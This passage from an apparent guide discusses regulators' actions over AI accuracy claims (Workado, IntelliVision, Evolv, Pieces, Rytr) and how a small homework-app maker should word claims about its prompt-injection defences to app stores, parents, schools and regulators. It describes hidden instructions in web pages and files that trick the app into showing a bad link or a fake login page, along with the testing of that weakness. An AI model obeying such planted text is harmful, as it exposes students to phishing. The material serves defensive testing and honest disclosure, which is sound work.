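*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students' Hugging Face model card for a family of detectors from the same project, lists an accuracy of 98.2% for the academic detector of this type and 98.4% for the best academic one. These figures appear under the heading "in-domain", which means that the test material was of the same kind as the training material. A reader who knew the term would have known not to apply the figures to marketing copy.

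Workado wrongly inferred that a detector with 98.3% accuracy on research abstracts would be as accurate on advertisements and blog posts. The study app's team makes the same inference when it assumes that the vendor's 2% holds for its own app, although the test conditions differ. In Workado's case, both the type of text and the AI programs that wrote it had changed. Another probable difference, which the FTC doesn't mention, is that the students scored whole abstracts, while Workado's customers got a verdict on each sentence. A single sentence gives a detector much less text to analyze.

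The two lower figures also measure different things. The 74.5% is accuracy, the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the detector classifies correctly, while the 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that it catches. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of each kind, the detector must have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, since 53.2% and 95.8% average to 74.5%. If a customer submitted such a mixture, about a third of the texts the detector cleared would be AI-written. With 98.3% accuracy on both kinds, the customer would expect fewer than one in fifty.

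Even the FTC confused the two measures. Its April 2025 announcement put the detector's accuracy on general text at 53%, and an official compared it to a coin toss. That comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector would catch AI-written copy, but it understates the model's overall performance, since a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writers. The FTC's error doesn't excuse Workado, because 74.5% is still far below 98.3%.

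The FTC charged Workado over its 98.3% accuracy claim, even though the figure came from a real test by the people who built the model. The complaint's single count alleges that the claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated" when Workado made it. The FTC also describes the statement about blog posts and Wikipedia as untrue, but that statement isn't part of the count. An integrator that is honest about where its model came from could therefore face the same charge over the percentage alone.

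### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 allows Workado to make a claim about how well its products detect AI content only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado needs that evidence each time it makes the claim, and the evidence must be good enough "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". Workado therefore couldn't support a new figure with a developer's best result and ignore a worse one from the same developer.

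The record-keeping duty is the most useful part for other integrators, because it shows what the FTC expects a company to be able to produce. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, complaints, any test that contradicts a claim, and any documents on how it kept training material out of the tests. It must also keep documents that explain why the test data suit "the expected use cases". The study app's team could not write such an explanation for the vendor's 2%, because the app meets only two of the nine conditions in the vendor's test.

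The order lasts 20 years and requires Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement. It imposes no fine, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that evidence can include independent testing but that the order already gave enough protection.

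The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a requirement that the company post a statement of the evidence for each claim on its website within a day of making the claim. The final order omits this requirement. Workado must still keep its evidence and show it to the FTC on request, but customers may never see it.

### IntelliVision and a supplier's claims to its trade customers

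IntelliVision, a California company, sells facial recognition software to manufacturers and integrators, which build it into products such as home security systems. Here the supplier made the claims. The FTC's *Complaint* separates false statements from unsupported ones more clearly than the Workado complaint does.

The FTC alleged that two claims by IntelliVision were false or misleading. The company told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its algorithms weren't among the 100 best on one main measure of error. It also advertised training on "millions of faces", but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

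The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's other claims were false *or* lacked support. The company had promised "zero gender or racial bias" and software that a photo or video could not fool. According to the FTC, it had no tests to support the first promise and too little testing to support the second. Absolute words like "zero" and "cannot" made the claims harder to support, because no finite test can rule out every error.

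IntelliVision settled, and the final order of January 2025 runs for 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The FTC's summary says the company may make claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake faces only if it has competent and reliable testing of the technology. An integrator that had copied "zero bias" into its own brochure would have repeated a claim that its supplier could not support. The complaint also shows that a supplier can face action for what it tells businesses as well as consumers.

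### Evolv and the test that was not independent

Evolv makes scanners that screen people for weapons as they enter schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and outperform metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which the FTC says led to a 50% false alarm rate.

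Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes the first charge as a trade-off between detection and false alarms. At average settings the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably, and at higher settings false alarms removed much of their advantage over a metal detector. A seller could honestly measure good detection at one setting and few false alarms at another, and still mislead a school that expected both at once. The study app's company could mislead people in the same way if it measures its filter's miss rate at a strict setting and then launches with a loose one to please students.

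The second charge is a clear example of misleading by omission. Evolv had promoted a report on its scanners from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. The word "independent" would mislead even if every number in such a report were correct. An integrator that writes "independently tested" about its vendor's model should know who paid for the test, who designed it and who could edit the report.

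Evolv agreed to an order that bans it from misrepresenting its products and tests and lets certain school customers cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. A federal court entered the order in December 2024. For a small company that sells to schools, losing contracts could hurt more than a modest fine.

### Pieces Technologies and a rate without a clear meaning

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, a hallucination being an answer in which the model makes something up. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that Pieces had made deceptive claims about accuracy. By then, at least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time.

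The attorney general found the figure "likely inaccurate," Healthcare Dive reported, but no court tested that finding. Pieces signed a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance and paid no money. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately.

The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the remedy requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. A hospital can't use a rate of severe hallucinations per 100,000 without knowing what counts as severe and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or individual facts. By the rule of three, a company would also have to check about 300,000 independent cases and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

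### Whether a supplier's evidence is a defence

Workado took its number from the model's makers, and the FTC treated that reliance as the problem. Citing the vendor's system card would explain where the study app's 2% figure came from, but wouldn't show that the figure applies to the app.

An integrator doesn't have to run every test itself, because a vendor's test can support a claim that stays within the test's conditions. For evidence to be competent and reliable under the Workado order, qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The definition doesn't require those people to work for the advertiser. If Workado had advertised 98.3% accuracy on ChatGPT-written research abstracts, and had used the students' model unchanged for that purpose, the students' published test might well have been enough.

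The case is harder when an integrator reports a vendor's figure with all its conditions and later learns that the vendor measured it wrongly. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a false and material claim can be deceptive even if the seller believed it. A careful record would still help the integrator by showing that it had a reasonable basis for the claim, which answers a charge that the claim was unsubstantiated. The FTC would also have less reason to spend its limited resources on the integrator than on the vendor. The integrator loses this protection if it leaves the figure on its page after learning of the error.

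EU law is also strict on this point. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel*, a 2013 case between two Austrian travel agencies, Team4 had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had agreed to this by contract, but they broke the agreement and gave rooms to its competitor. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a claim meets the Directive's conditions for a misleading practice, there is no need to show that the company was careless as well. Team4 therefore could not defend its advertisement by pointing to the hotels' breach of contract.

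In the UK, a company facing criminal prosecution can defend itself by showing that it relied on information from someone else, but only if it also took all reasonable precautions. Asking the vendor about the test conditions and keeping the reply would be an obvious precaution.

### When a supplier answers for its customers' claims

A vendor is responsible for its own statements, as the IntelliVision case shows. In the US, it may also be responsible for an integrator's statements under the means and instrumentalities doctrine, by which a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The FTC explained the doctrine's limits in December 2025, when it cancelled an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service.

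The FTC brought the original case against Rytr in 2024, under the previous administration. Rytr's service could write product reviews, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means for deception and that offering the service was an unfair practice. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman.

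In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new majority concluded that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation. It identifies at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
- The product is deceptive by nature.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

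None of these applied to Rytr, according to the FTC. The company hadn't written deceptive advertisements, and its service had honest uses, such as producing a first draft of a review for the user to edit. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The FTC also found that the complaint didn't adequately allege substantial harm to consumers, which an unfairness charge requires. It quoted Ferguson's earlier objection that the same theory would also apply to makers of pencils and printers.

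The timing of the decision was partly political. A presidential order on AI and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the FTC to review past orders and set aside those that unduly burden AI innovation. The decision therefore reflects one majority's reading of the law, and a later majority could read the law differently. But its three situations draw on older court cases and FTC precedents, so they are a reasonable guide for now.

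For an AI vendor, the greatest risk is probably supplying misleading marketing material. If a vendor gave its customers a misleading badge for their store pages that read "protected against 98% of attacks", both companies could face action. A vendor that publishes an accurate system card with its conditions is in a much better position if an integrator then leaves them out. That could change if the integrator sent the vendor a draft store page that said "blocks 99.8%", because the vendor would then have reason to know what the integrator was about to tell the public.

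### What the FTC has pursued since Rytr

When the FTC announced the Rytr decision, it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. Four months earlier, under the current administration, it had voted 3–0 for the Workado order, which also targeted false claims about AI. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes the policy as less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against deceptive statements about them.

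The first settlement, with Growth Cave, came within weeks. The company had advertised software that would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). The FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. By August 2026 there was also a proposed order against Air AI, with an $18 million judgment, for allegedly making false promises to small businesses about earnings and refunds.

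In another case, a media company and two marketing firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to anyone and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The media company agreed to pay $880,000 and the marketing firms $25,000 each.

All of these are settlements or proposed settlements, and none concerns a safety test. The companies allegedly promised income that customers didn't earn or technology that didn't exist, and those allegations are easier to prove than misuse of a test result. Workado therefore remains the closest guide to how the FTC would view an inherited robustness figure, though a settled complaint doesn't bind a court. An integrator also can't rely on federal priorities alone, because states enforce their own consumer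 laws, as Texas did against Pieces.

A policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 applies more directly to the study app. As DiResta summarises it, the FTC accepts that AI systems make mistakes and doesn't treat a wrong answer as a violation by itself, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. The proposal also allows companies to correct users' expectations with a disclosure that is clear and conspicuous and not buried in the terms of service. By that standard, the study app could lawfully show a student a wrong date for a battle, but its maker could get into trouble for a store page that promised 99.8% correct answers based on someone else's test.

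## What to tell app stores, users, business customers and regulators

The study app's company still has to write its safety claims. Suppose version 3.2 has now gone through its planned tests. In 300 varied trials with English web pages and text files, the planted link never appeared on the screen. A hired tester attacked the app for two days and found no way to make it appear. The filter wrongly blocked 9 of 300 harmless files, and the app refused all 40 plainly harmful requests the team sent.

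Four audiences will read claims based on these results, and each has a different decision to make.

| Audience | What it decides | What it asks for | Detail it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Whether to list the app, and for what ages | Answers to set questions and a working copy of the app | Features, data flows, likely content |
| Users and parents | Whether to install the app, believe an answer or follow a link | Usually nothing | A sentence or two at the right moment |
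| Business customer, such as a school | Whether to buy, for which students and on what terms | Evidence and contract terms | Results with all their test conditions |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, order a change or impose a fine | The documents behind a claim | Everything, including what is missing |

### App stores

Both big app stores rely heavily on what developers declare. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to answer the age-rating questions honestly and warn that a wrong rating could trigger a government inquiry. Apple has told developers to take AI assistants and chatbots into account, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*. The maker of a homework app therefore has to consider what students can get the model to write, as well as what its own staff wrote. The questionnaire now covers medical and wellness information, as Denipitiyage et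 al. (2026) note in *QwenSafe*, and an app that helps with biology homework will produce some.

The answer to a newer question could determine whether teenagers can use the app. Since 16 November 2026, Apple has asked whether an app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, according to Apple's developer news page. Apps with such a companion are rated at least 18+, and developers must answer for every app by 12 January 2027. The company never designed a companion, but students might try to turn the app into one. In a study of the generative AI apps that children use most, the family-safety company Aura found that sexual or romantic role-play made up 36.4% of companion interactions and homework help 13.1%, as PPC Land reports. People open a homework helper for other reasons, so its share of role-play should be much lower. The team should still try to start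 a sexual or romantic role-play with version 3.2 before it answers "no".

Neither store lets an integrator pass responsibility for the model's output to the vendor. Google holds developers responsible for ensuring that their generative AI apps don't produce offensive content, and its examples of violations include content that encourages self-harm. Under its *AI-Generated Content* policy, users must be able to report offensive output without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to improve their filters. Google exempts apps that only summarise documents, but the study app also answers questions in a chat, so the policy covers it. Apple's guideline on chatbots requires a filter for objectionable material, a way to report content, and timely responses to reports. The guideline applies to software that isn't part of the app's own program file, which probably includes a model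 on a vendor's servers.

Apple also requires developers to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI, and to get the user's explicit permission first. In two posts on Apple's developer forum, *iOS App Review* and *My App Review Rejection*, developers quote rejections from Apple's reviewers for failing to explain what data the app sends and to whom. The study app therefore needs a permission screen that names the vendor before the app sends a student's first question. On Google Play, developers describe their data practices in a form that becomes a label in the store. Google reviews the form but tells developers "You alone are responsible" for its accuracy.

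Google also prohibits misleading information in the titles, descriptions and screenshots of app listings. Apple bans "unverifiable product claims" in subtitles and, since 16 October 2026, in the promotional images and videos for search results and product pages, according to *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026). A banner that said "99.8% safe" would be an obvious candidate for rejection. Apple can also remove an app for misleading marketing outside the store, so moving the banner to the company's website wouldn't remove the risk.

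Neither Apple nor Google asks in its AI rules for robustness evidence such as an attack success rate, a system card or a test of the assembled app. In *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content*, Google encourages safety testing and recommends guides to it, but doesn't ask developers to submit the results. Apple comes closest with its rule on health measurements, which requires developers to disclose the data and methods behind an accuracy claim. Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. It has no similar rule for claims about resistance to attacks.

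Self-declared labels have often proved wrong. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) describes a study that checked 5,102 iPhone privacy labels against the apps' code and behavior. It found 67% of the labels inconsistent with what the apps did, mostly because developers had left out some of the data they collected or their reasons for collecting it. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. Such errors needn't be dishonest, since lawyers may write the privacy policy while developers fill in the label, as *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) points out in its analysis of 474,669 apps. These studies concern privacy, but a developer should find it easier to know what data an app collects than how well it resists attacks, so there is little reason to expect more accurate answers about safety.

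Age ratings have similar problems. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* describes how two child-safety groups working with a researcher found, in 24 hours, more than 200 apps with content or features that worried them, all rated for ages 4, 9 or 12 and up. PPC Land reports on a catalogue of AI companion apps that includes "Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI", which is rated Everyone and has a million downloads. How thoroughly Apple checks age ratings isn't public. In its *Letter to Apple re app age limits* (2026), the Office of Senator Ossoff asked how many people Apple employs to enforce the ratings and how it measures whether the ratings work.

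An app's listing in the store is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. The company also can't advertise the listing as evidence, because Apple forbids developers from implying that it endorses a claim about an app's quality.

### Users

A parent decides once whether to install the app, but a student may decide twenty times in an evening whether to trust an answer or tap a link. An attack success rate helps with neither decision, and many people would misread it. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow, but a majority chose it only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day. Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that forecasters need to say what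 the percentage refers to.

The same advice applies to "fewer than 1%". The study app's figure is a share of attacks, but a parent could easily take it for a share of students, pages or evenings. Reporting the share of attacks that failed instead creates another problem. Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that people rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". "99% of attacks failed" would probably sound better to parents than "up to 1 in 100 may succeed", although both describe the same limit.

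A badge probably wouldn't do much better. Participants in the study behind *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* found privacy labels useful when they saw examples, but some thought them vague and many didn't trust them. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites research in which users struggled with the labels' technical terms, and the labels did little to help them manage their privacy. For the study app, it makes more sense to state the limit in plain words next to the link and tell the student what to do: "Hidden text can trick this app into showing a bad link. Never type a password on a page it sends you to."

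The law prescribes some warnings. EU law already requires the company to tell students that they are dealing with an AI. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and goes further. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Under the text signed in 2025, the operator must:

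- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish its details online;
- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break;
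- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material away from those minors.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

SB 243 probably doesn't cover a plain homework helper. It excludes bots used only for certain purposes, including "productivity and analysis related to source information", and explaining a student's lecture notes fits that description fairly well. Because the bot must be used "only" for those purposes, the exclusion would be much harder to claim if the company gave the tutor a name and a personality and let it remember how a student felt last week. Without the exclusion, the company would need the self-harm protocol as well as the warnings, and it would have to keep the published protocol true, like its other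 safety claims.

Other states may follow. Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills for study in 2026, one on companion chatbots and minors, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* from the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS, 2026).

### Business customers

A school can use far more detail than a parent, and it needs the detail because it makes the decision for hundreds of students. The company should give it an evidence file with a one-page summary. The head teacher will probably read only the summary, while the person who runs the school's computers needs the rest:

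- the exact claim, the app version it covers, and the date on which it expires;
- the test conditions, the number of trials and how the team graded them;
- the false refusals from the same version;
- what the team didn't test;
- the vendor's evidence about the model, kept apart from the company's evidence about the app;
- someone to contact when something goes wrong.

The file also has to state what the school must do for the claim to hold. The school must not use the app for grading or admissions. It should tell students not to type passwords on pages the app sends them to, and it should pass on reports of suspicious links the same day. If it teaches French with the app, it should know that the 300 trials don't cover French texts.

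Some schools will never see the file. In autumn 2026, Apple began letting schools buy app subscriptions in volume through Apple School Manager, and the option is on by default. A school could therefore buy 400 seats based on a store page written for parents. The company can switch the option off or put the ban on grading in the store description, where every buyer will see it.

A school that buys the app will probably tell parents that it is safe. This claim is also inherited, because it relies on the company's evidence, and the school could easily shorten "no failures in 300 trials with English pages and text files" to "fully tested". The company can prevent much of this by giving the school a short paragraph for parents that uses the same words as the notice inside the app.

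### Regulators

A regulator usually starts with a claim the company has published and asks what supports it. The company should be able to trace that claim from the dated page where it appeared to the version of the app at that time, the test report, and the raw trials. If any of these records is missing, the company will have to reconstruct it from memory months later, when the engineer who ran the tests may have left.

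A reply is easier to trust when it separates three kinds of statement. "The link did not appear in any of 300 trials" is an observation. "The true rate is probably below 1% for attacks like these" is an inference from that observation. "We considered that low enough to launch" is a judgement, which the regulator may dispute even if it accepts the other two statements. The company should admit that its budget determined the 1% threshold, since the records will show this anyway.

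The reply should also state what the team doesn't know, such as whether the vendor's scanner was on during the vendor's test, and give the date the team asked the vendor about it. An authority may fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply, but a truthful "we don't know" is neither. If the vendor supplied documents in confidence, the company should check its contract and identify them as confidential before sending them.

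### Five claims rewritten

No test supports the claim **"99.8% safe"**, because the figure came from multiplying two rates. Even a measured figure wouldn't justify the claim, because "safe" seems to cover every harm, including bad advice about diets, and the trials covered only one kind of attack.

The company should not describe the study app as **"protected by the vendor's industry-leading safety"**. Many of a vendor's protections exist only in its own products, and the study app has the vendor's optional scanner turned off. "Industry-leading" is a comparison, so it needs a shared benchmark and a date, and the ranking may change within months. The company should still name the vendor where students need to know who receives their data.

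No finite test can support the claim **"Blocks all harmful content"**. Even if none of the 40 harmful test requests succeeded, about 7% of similar requests could still succeed. The company's filter looks only for hidden instructions, so the app relies on the model's own refusals to stop harmful answers. The claim could also lead the company to tell Apple that unsuitable content never appears.

**"Independently tested"** would suggest more distance between the company and the tester than there was, because the company chose and paid the tester. The word "independent" did the same for the weapons-scanner maker Evolv. Google's store label for apps that have had an independent security review can also mislead. Google explains that the reviewers work on the developer's behalf and don't verify the developer's data declarations. The company can avoid the problem by saying who paid, what the tester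 attacked and for how long.

Parents could easily mistake **"Compliant with the AI Act"** for an official approval, but no authority has examined the app, and the Act requires little of a homework helper. EU consumer law bans false claims of approval outright. Since 27 September 2026, it has also banned sellers from presenting a legal requirement that applies to every product of the same kind as a special feature of their own.

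The table shows what the company could write instead.

| Old claim | Store listing | Inside the app | School's evidence file | Reply to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "99.8% safe" | "Scans web pages and files for hidden instructions before the AI reads them." | "Hidden text can trick this app into showing a bad link. We have tested our protection only in English. Never type a password on a page it sends you to." | "In 300 trials of version 3.2 with English web pages and text files, the planted link never appeared. The true rate for attacks like these could still be up to about 1%. We have not tested other languages." | The school's text, with the trial records, the grading program and the way we chose the attacks |
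| "Protected by the vendor's industry-leading safety" | Nothing | "We send your questions and files to [vendor], whose AI writes the answers. Do you agree?" | "[Vendor] trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Its optional scanner is off in our app. Its published results do not measure our app." | The table of test conditions, with "unknown" left in |
| "Blocks all harmful content" | Nothing; the age-rating answers allow for unsuitable content | "This app can give wrong or harmful answers. Tap the flag to report one." | "The app refused all 40 plainly harmful requests we sent. That is too few to show how often it fails. We have not tested long conversations. The filter wrongly blocked 9 of 300 harmless files." | The school's text, with the 40 requests and the answers |
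| "Independently tested" | Nothing | Nothing | "We paid an outside tester to attack version 3.2 for two days. She found no way to make it show a planted link. Her full report is attached." | The contract, the report and our messages about drafts |
| "Compliant with the AI Act" | "For homework. Not for grading or admissions." | "You are talking to an AI." | "We treat the app as an ordinary AI system because it is for homework. Do not use it for grading or admissions." | Our dated reasons for that classification and a copy of the store page |

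Apple can check the app store claim about scanning. The app maker can include a sample page with hidden instructions in its notes to the reviewer, who can then watch the filter stop it.

The versions differ in length, so the company has to check that they agree. A short version may leave out detail, but someone who acted on it shouldn't feel deceived after reading the longest one. Two of the company's first drafts failed this check. The text inside the app didn't mention languages, although students upload French and Spanish texts and, according to the school's file, nobody had tested them. The gap in long conversations appeared only in the draft for regulators, although a school that expects students to chat all evening would want to know about it.

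The company should also compare its store answers with its privacy policy. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* cites an automated comparison of iPhone apps' privacy labels and policies, which found possible discrepancies in 88% of the apps. A five-person company can avoid most of these by keeping one record of what it knows about the app and writing every disclosure from it.

### Whether careful wording costs too much

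The company's sales lead could reasonably object that a rival will write "100% safe for teens" and win the customer. Parents compare store pages quickly, neither store asks for proof, and the reports on age ratings show that apps with unsuitable ratings get into the stores. An honest company can lose sales this way, and it can't count on a regulator to stop the rival soon.

But admitting uncertainty may reduce trust less than the sales lead fears. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range with a figure reduced people's trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The figures were about subjects such as unemployment, not products, so the result may not apply to a store page. Still, it suggests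 that telling a school "up to about 1%" is better than telling it "no system is perfect".

The company doesn't have to list its weaknesses in a banner, since the law lets it leave out safety claims altogether. The banner can show how well the app explains photosynthesis instead. The company can compete on safety when selling to schools, which are more likely to ask questions. There, the 300 trials and the tester's report give it an advantage over a rival with only a slogan. If a rival's slogan is false, the company can sue over false advertising in the US or complain to the Advertising Standards Authority in the UK.

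The company should publish what kinds of material it has tested, but keep the successful attacks, the filter's rules and any unrepaired weakness to itself. It can show schools and regulators more of this in confidence. The engineer objects that candour helps attackers. Reading "We have tested our protection only in English" does save them some effort by suggesting French, but anyone can download the app and try a French page within minutes.

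It is better to close a serious gap than to hide it. The team has already removed photographs, so attackers gain nothing from learning that it never tested them. Until it has tested French pages, it could remove those too, or show only links from an approved list when a page isn't in English. If the company can do neither, students still need the warning because they might type a password into a fake page.

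### When a claim has to change

The study app's claim already has an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. The company also has to plan whom to tell and how to handle new rules and its own mistakes.

| Event | What happens to the claim | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| The model, system prompt, filter or accepted file types change | It doesn't carry over to the new version without a new test | Schools; the store, if features or its answers change |
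| The vendor changes its safeguards or corrects a result | The company suspends any statement that depends on them | Schools whose file contains the statement |
| Someone reports a successful attack | The company withdraws it the same day and investigates | Affected students first, then schools and the vendor; authorities if the law requires it |
| The team finds a mistake in its own test | The company withdraws it and explains the mistake | Everyone who received the figure |
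| Three months pass | It expires unless the company renews it | Schools |
| A store adds a question, or a law changes | The company checks every version | The store; users, if a warning changes |

Suppose a teacher reports that a French worksheet made the app show a fake login page. The claim about English material is still strictly true, but the company should suspend that claim because the same trick might work in English. The company should first save the worksheet and the logs, then switch off file uploads. Within hours, it should tell the students who saw the page to change any password they typed. It should also tell the school which classes used the worksheet. It should send the worksheet to the vendor too, since the weakness may be in the model and affect other apps.

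If the attack exposed students' personal data held by the company, EU data protection law generally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the students at risk. The separate duty to report a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights could apply even if no data leaked.

Apple doesn't need a report of every failed test, but it does require descriptions, screenshots and privacy information to stay accurate as the app changes. Its October 2026 revision also clarifies that developers may not add functions after approval that were missing from the version Apple reviewed, so the app company can't quietly switch photographs back on from its own server. If Apple finds a problem first, it may respond as it does under its rules for apps with user-generated content. Since June 2026, it has asked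 developers of those apps to remove the offending material and provide a plan for improvement, and it may take the app down until they show progress, according to ConductAtlas's (2026) comparison of the old and new texts.

If people have already relied on the sentence, the company should send them a correction as well as delete it from the store page. For a school that bought the app because of the 1% figure, the correction should repeat the old claim, say what was wrong with it, give the dates it appeared and explain what the school should do now. The company should also ask the school to correct any letter to parents that used the figure. The company needs to keep the withdrawn page and the evidence behind it, because a regulator may ask about the claim long after it has been removed.
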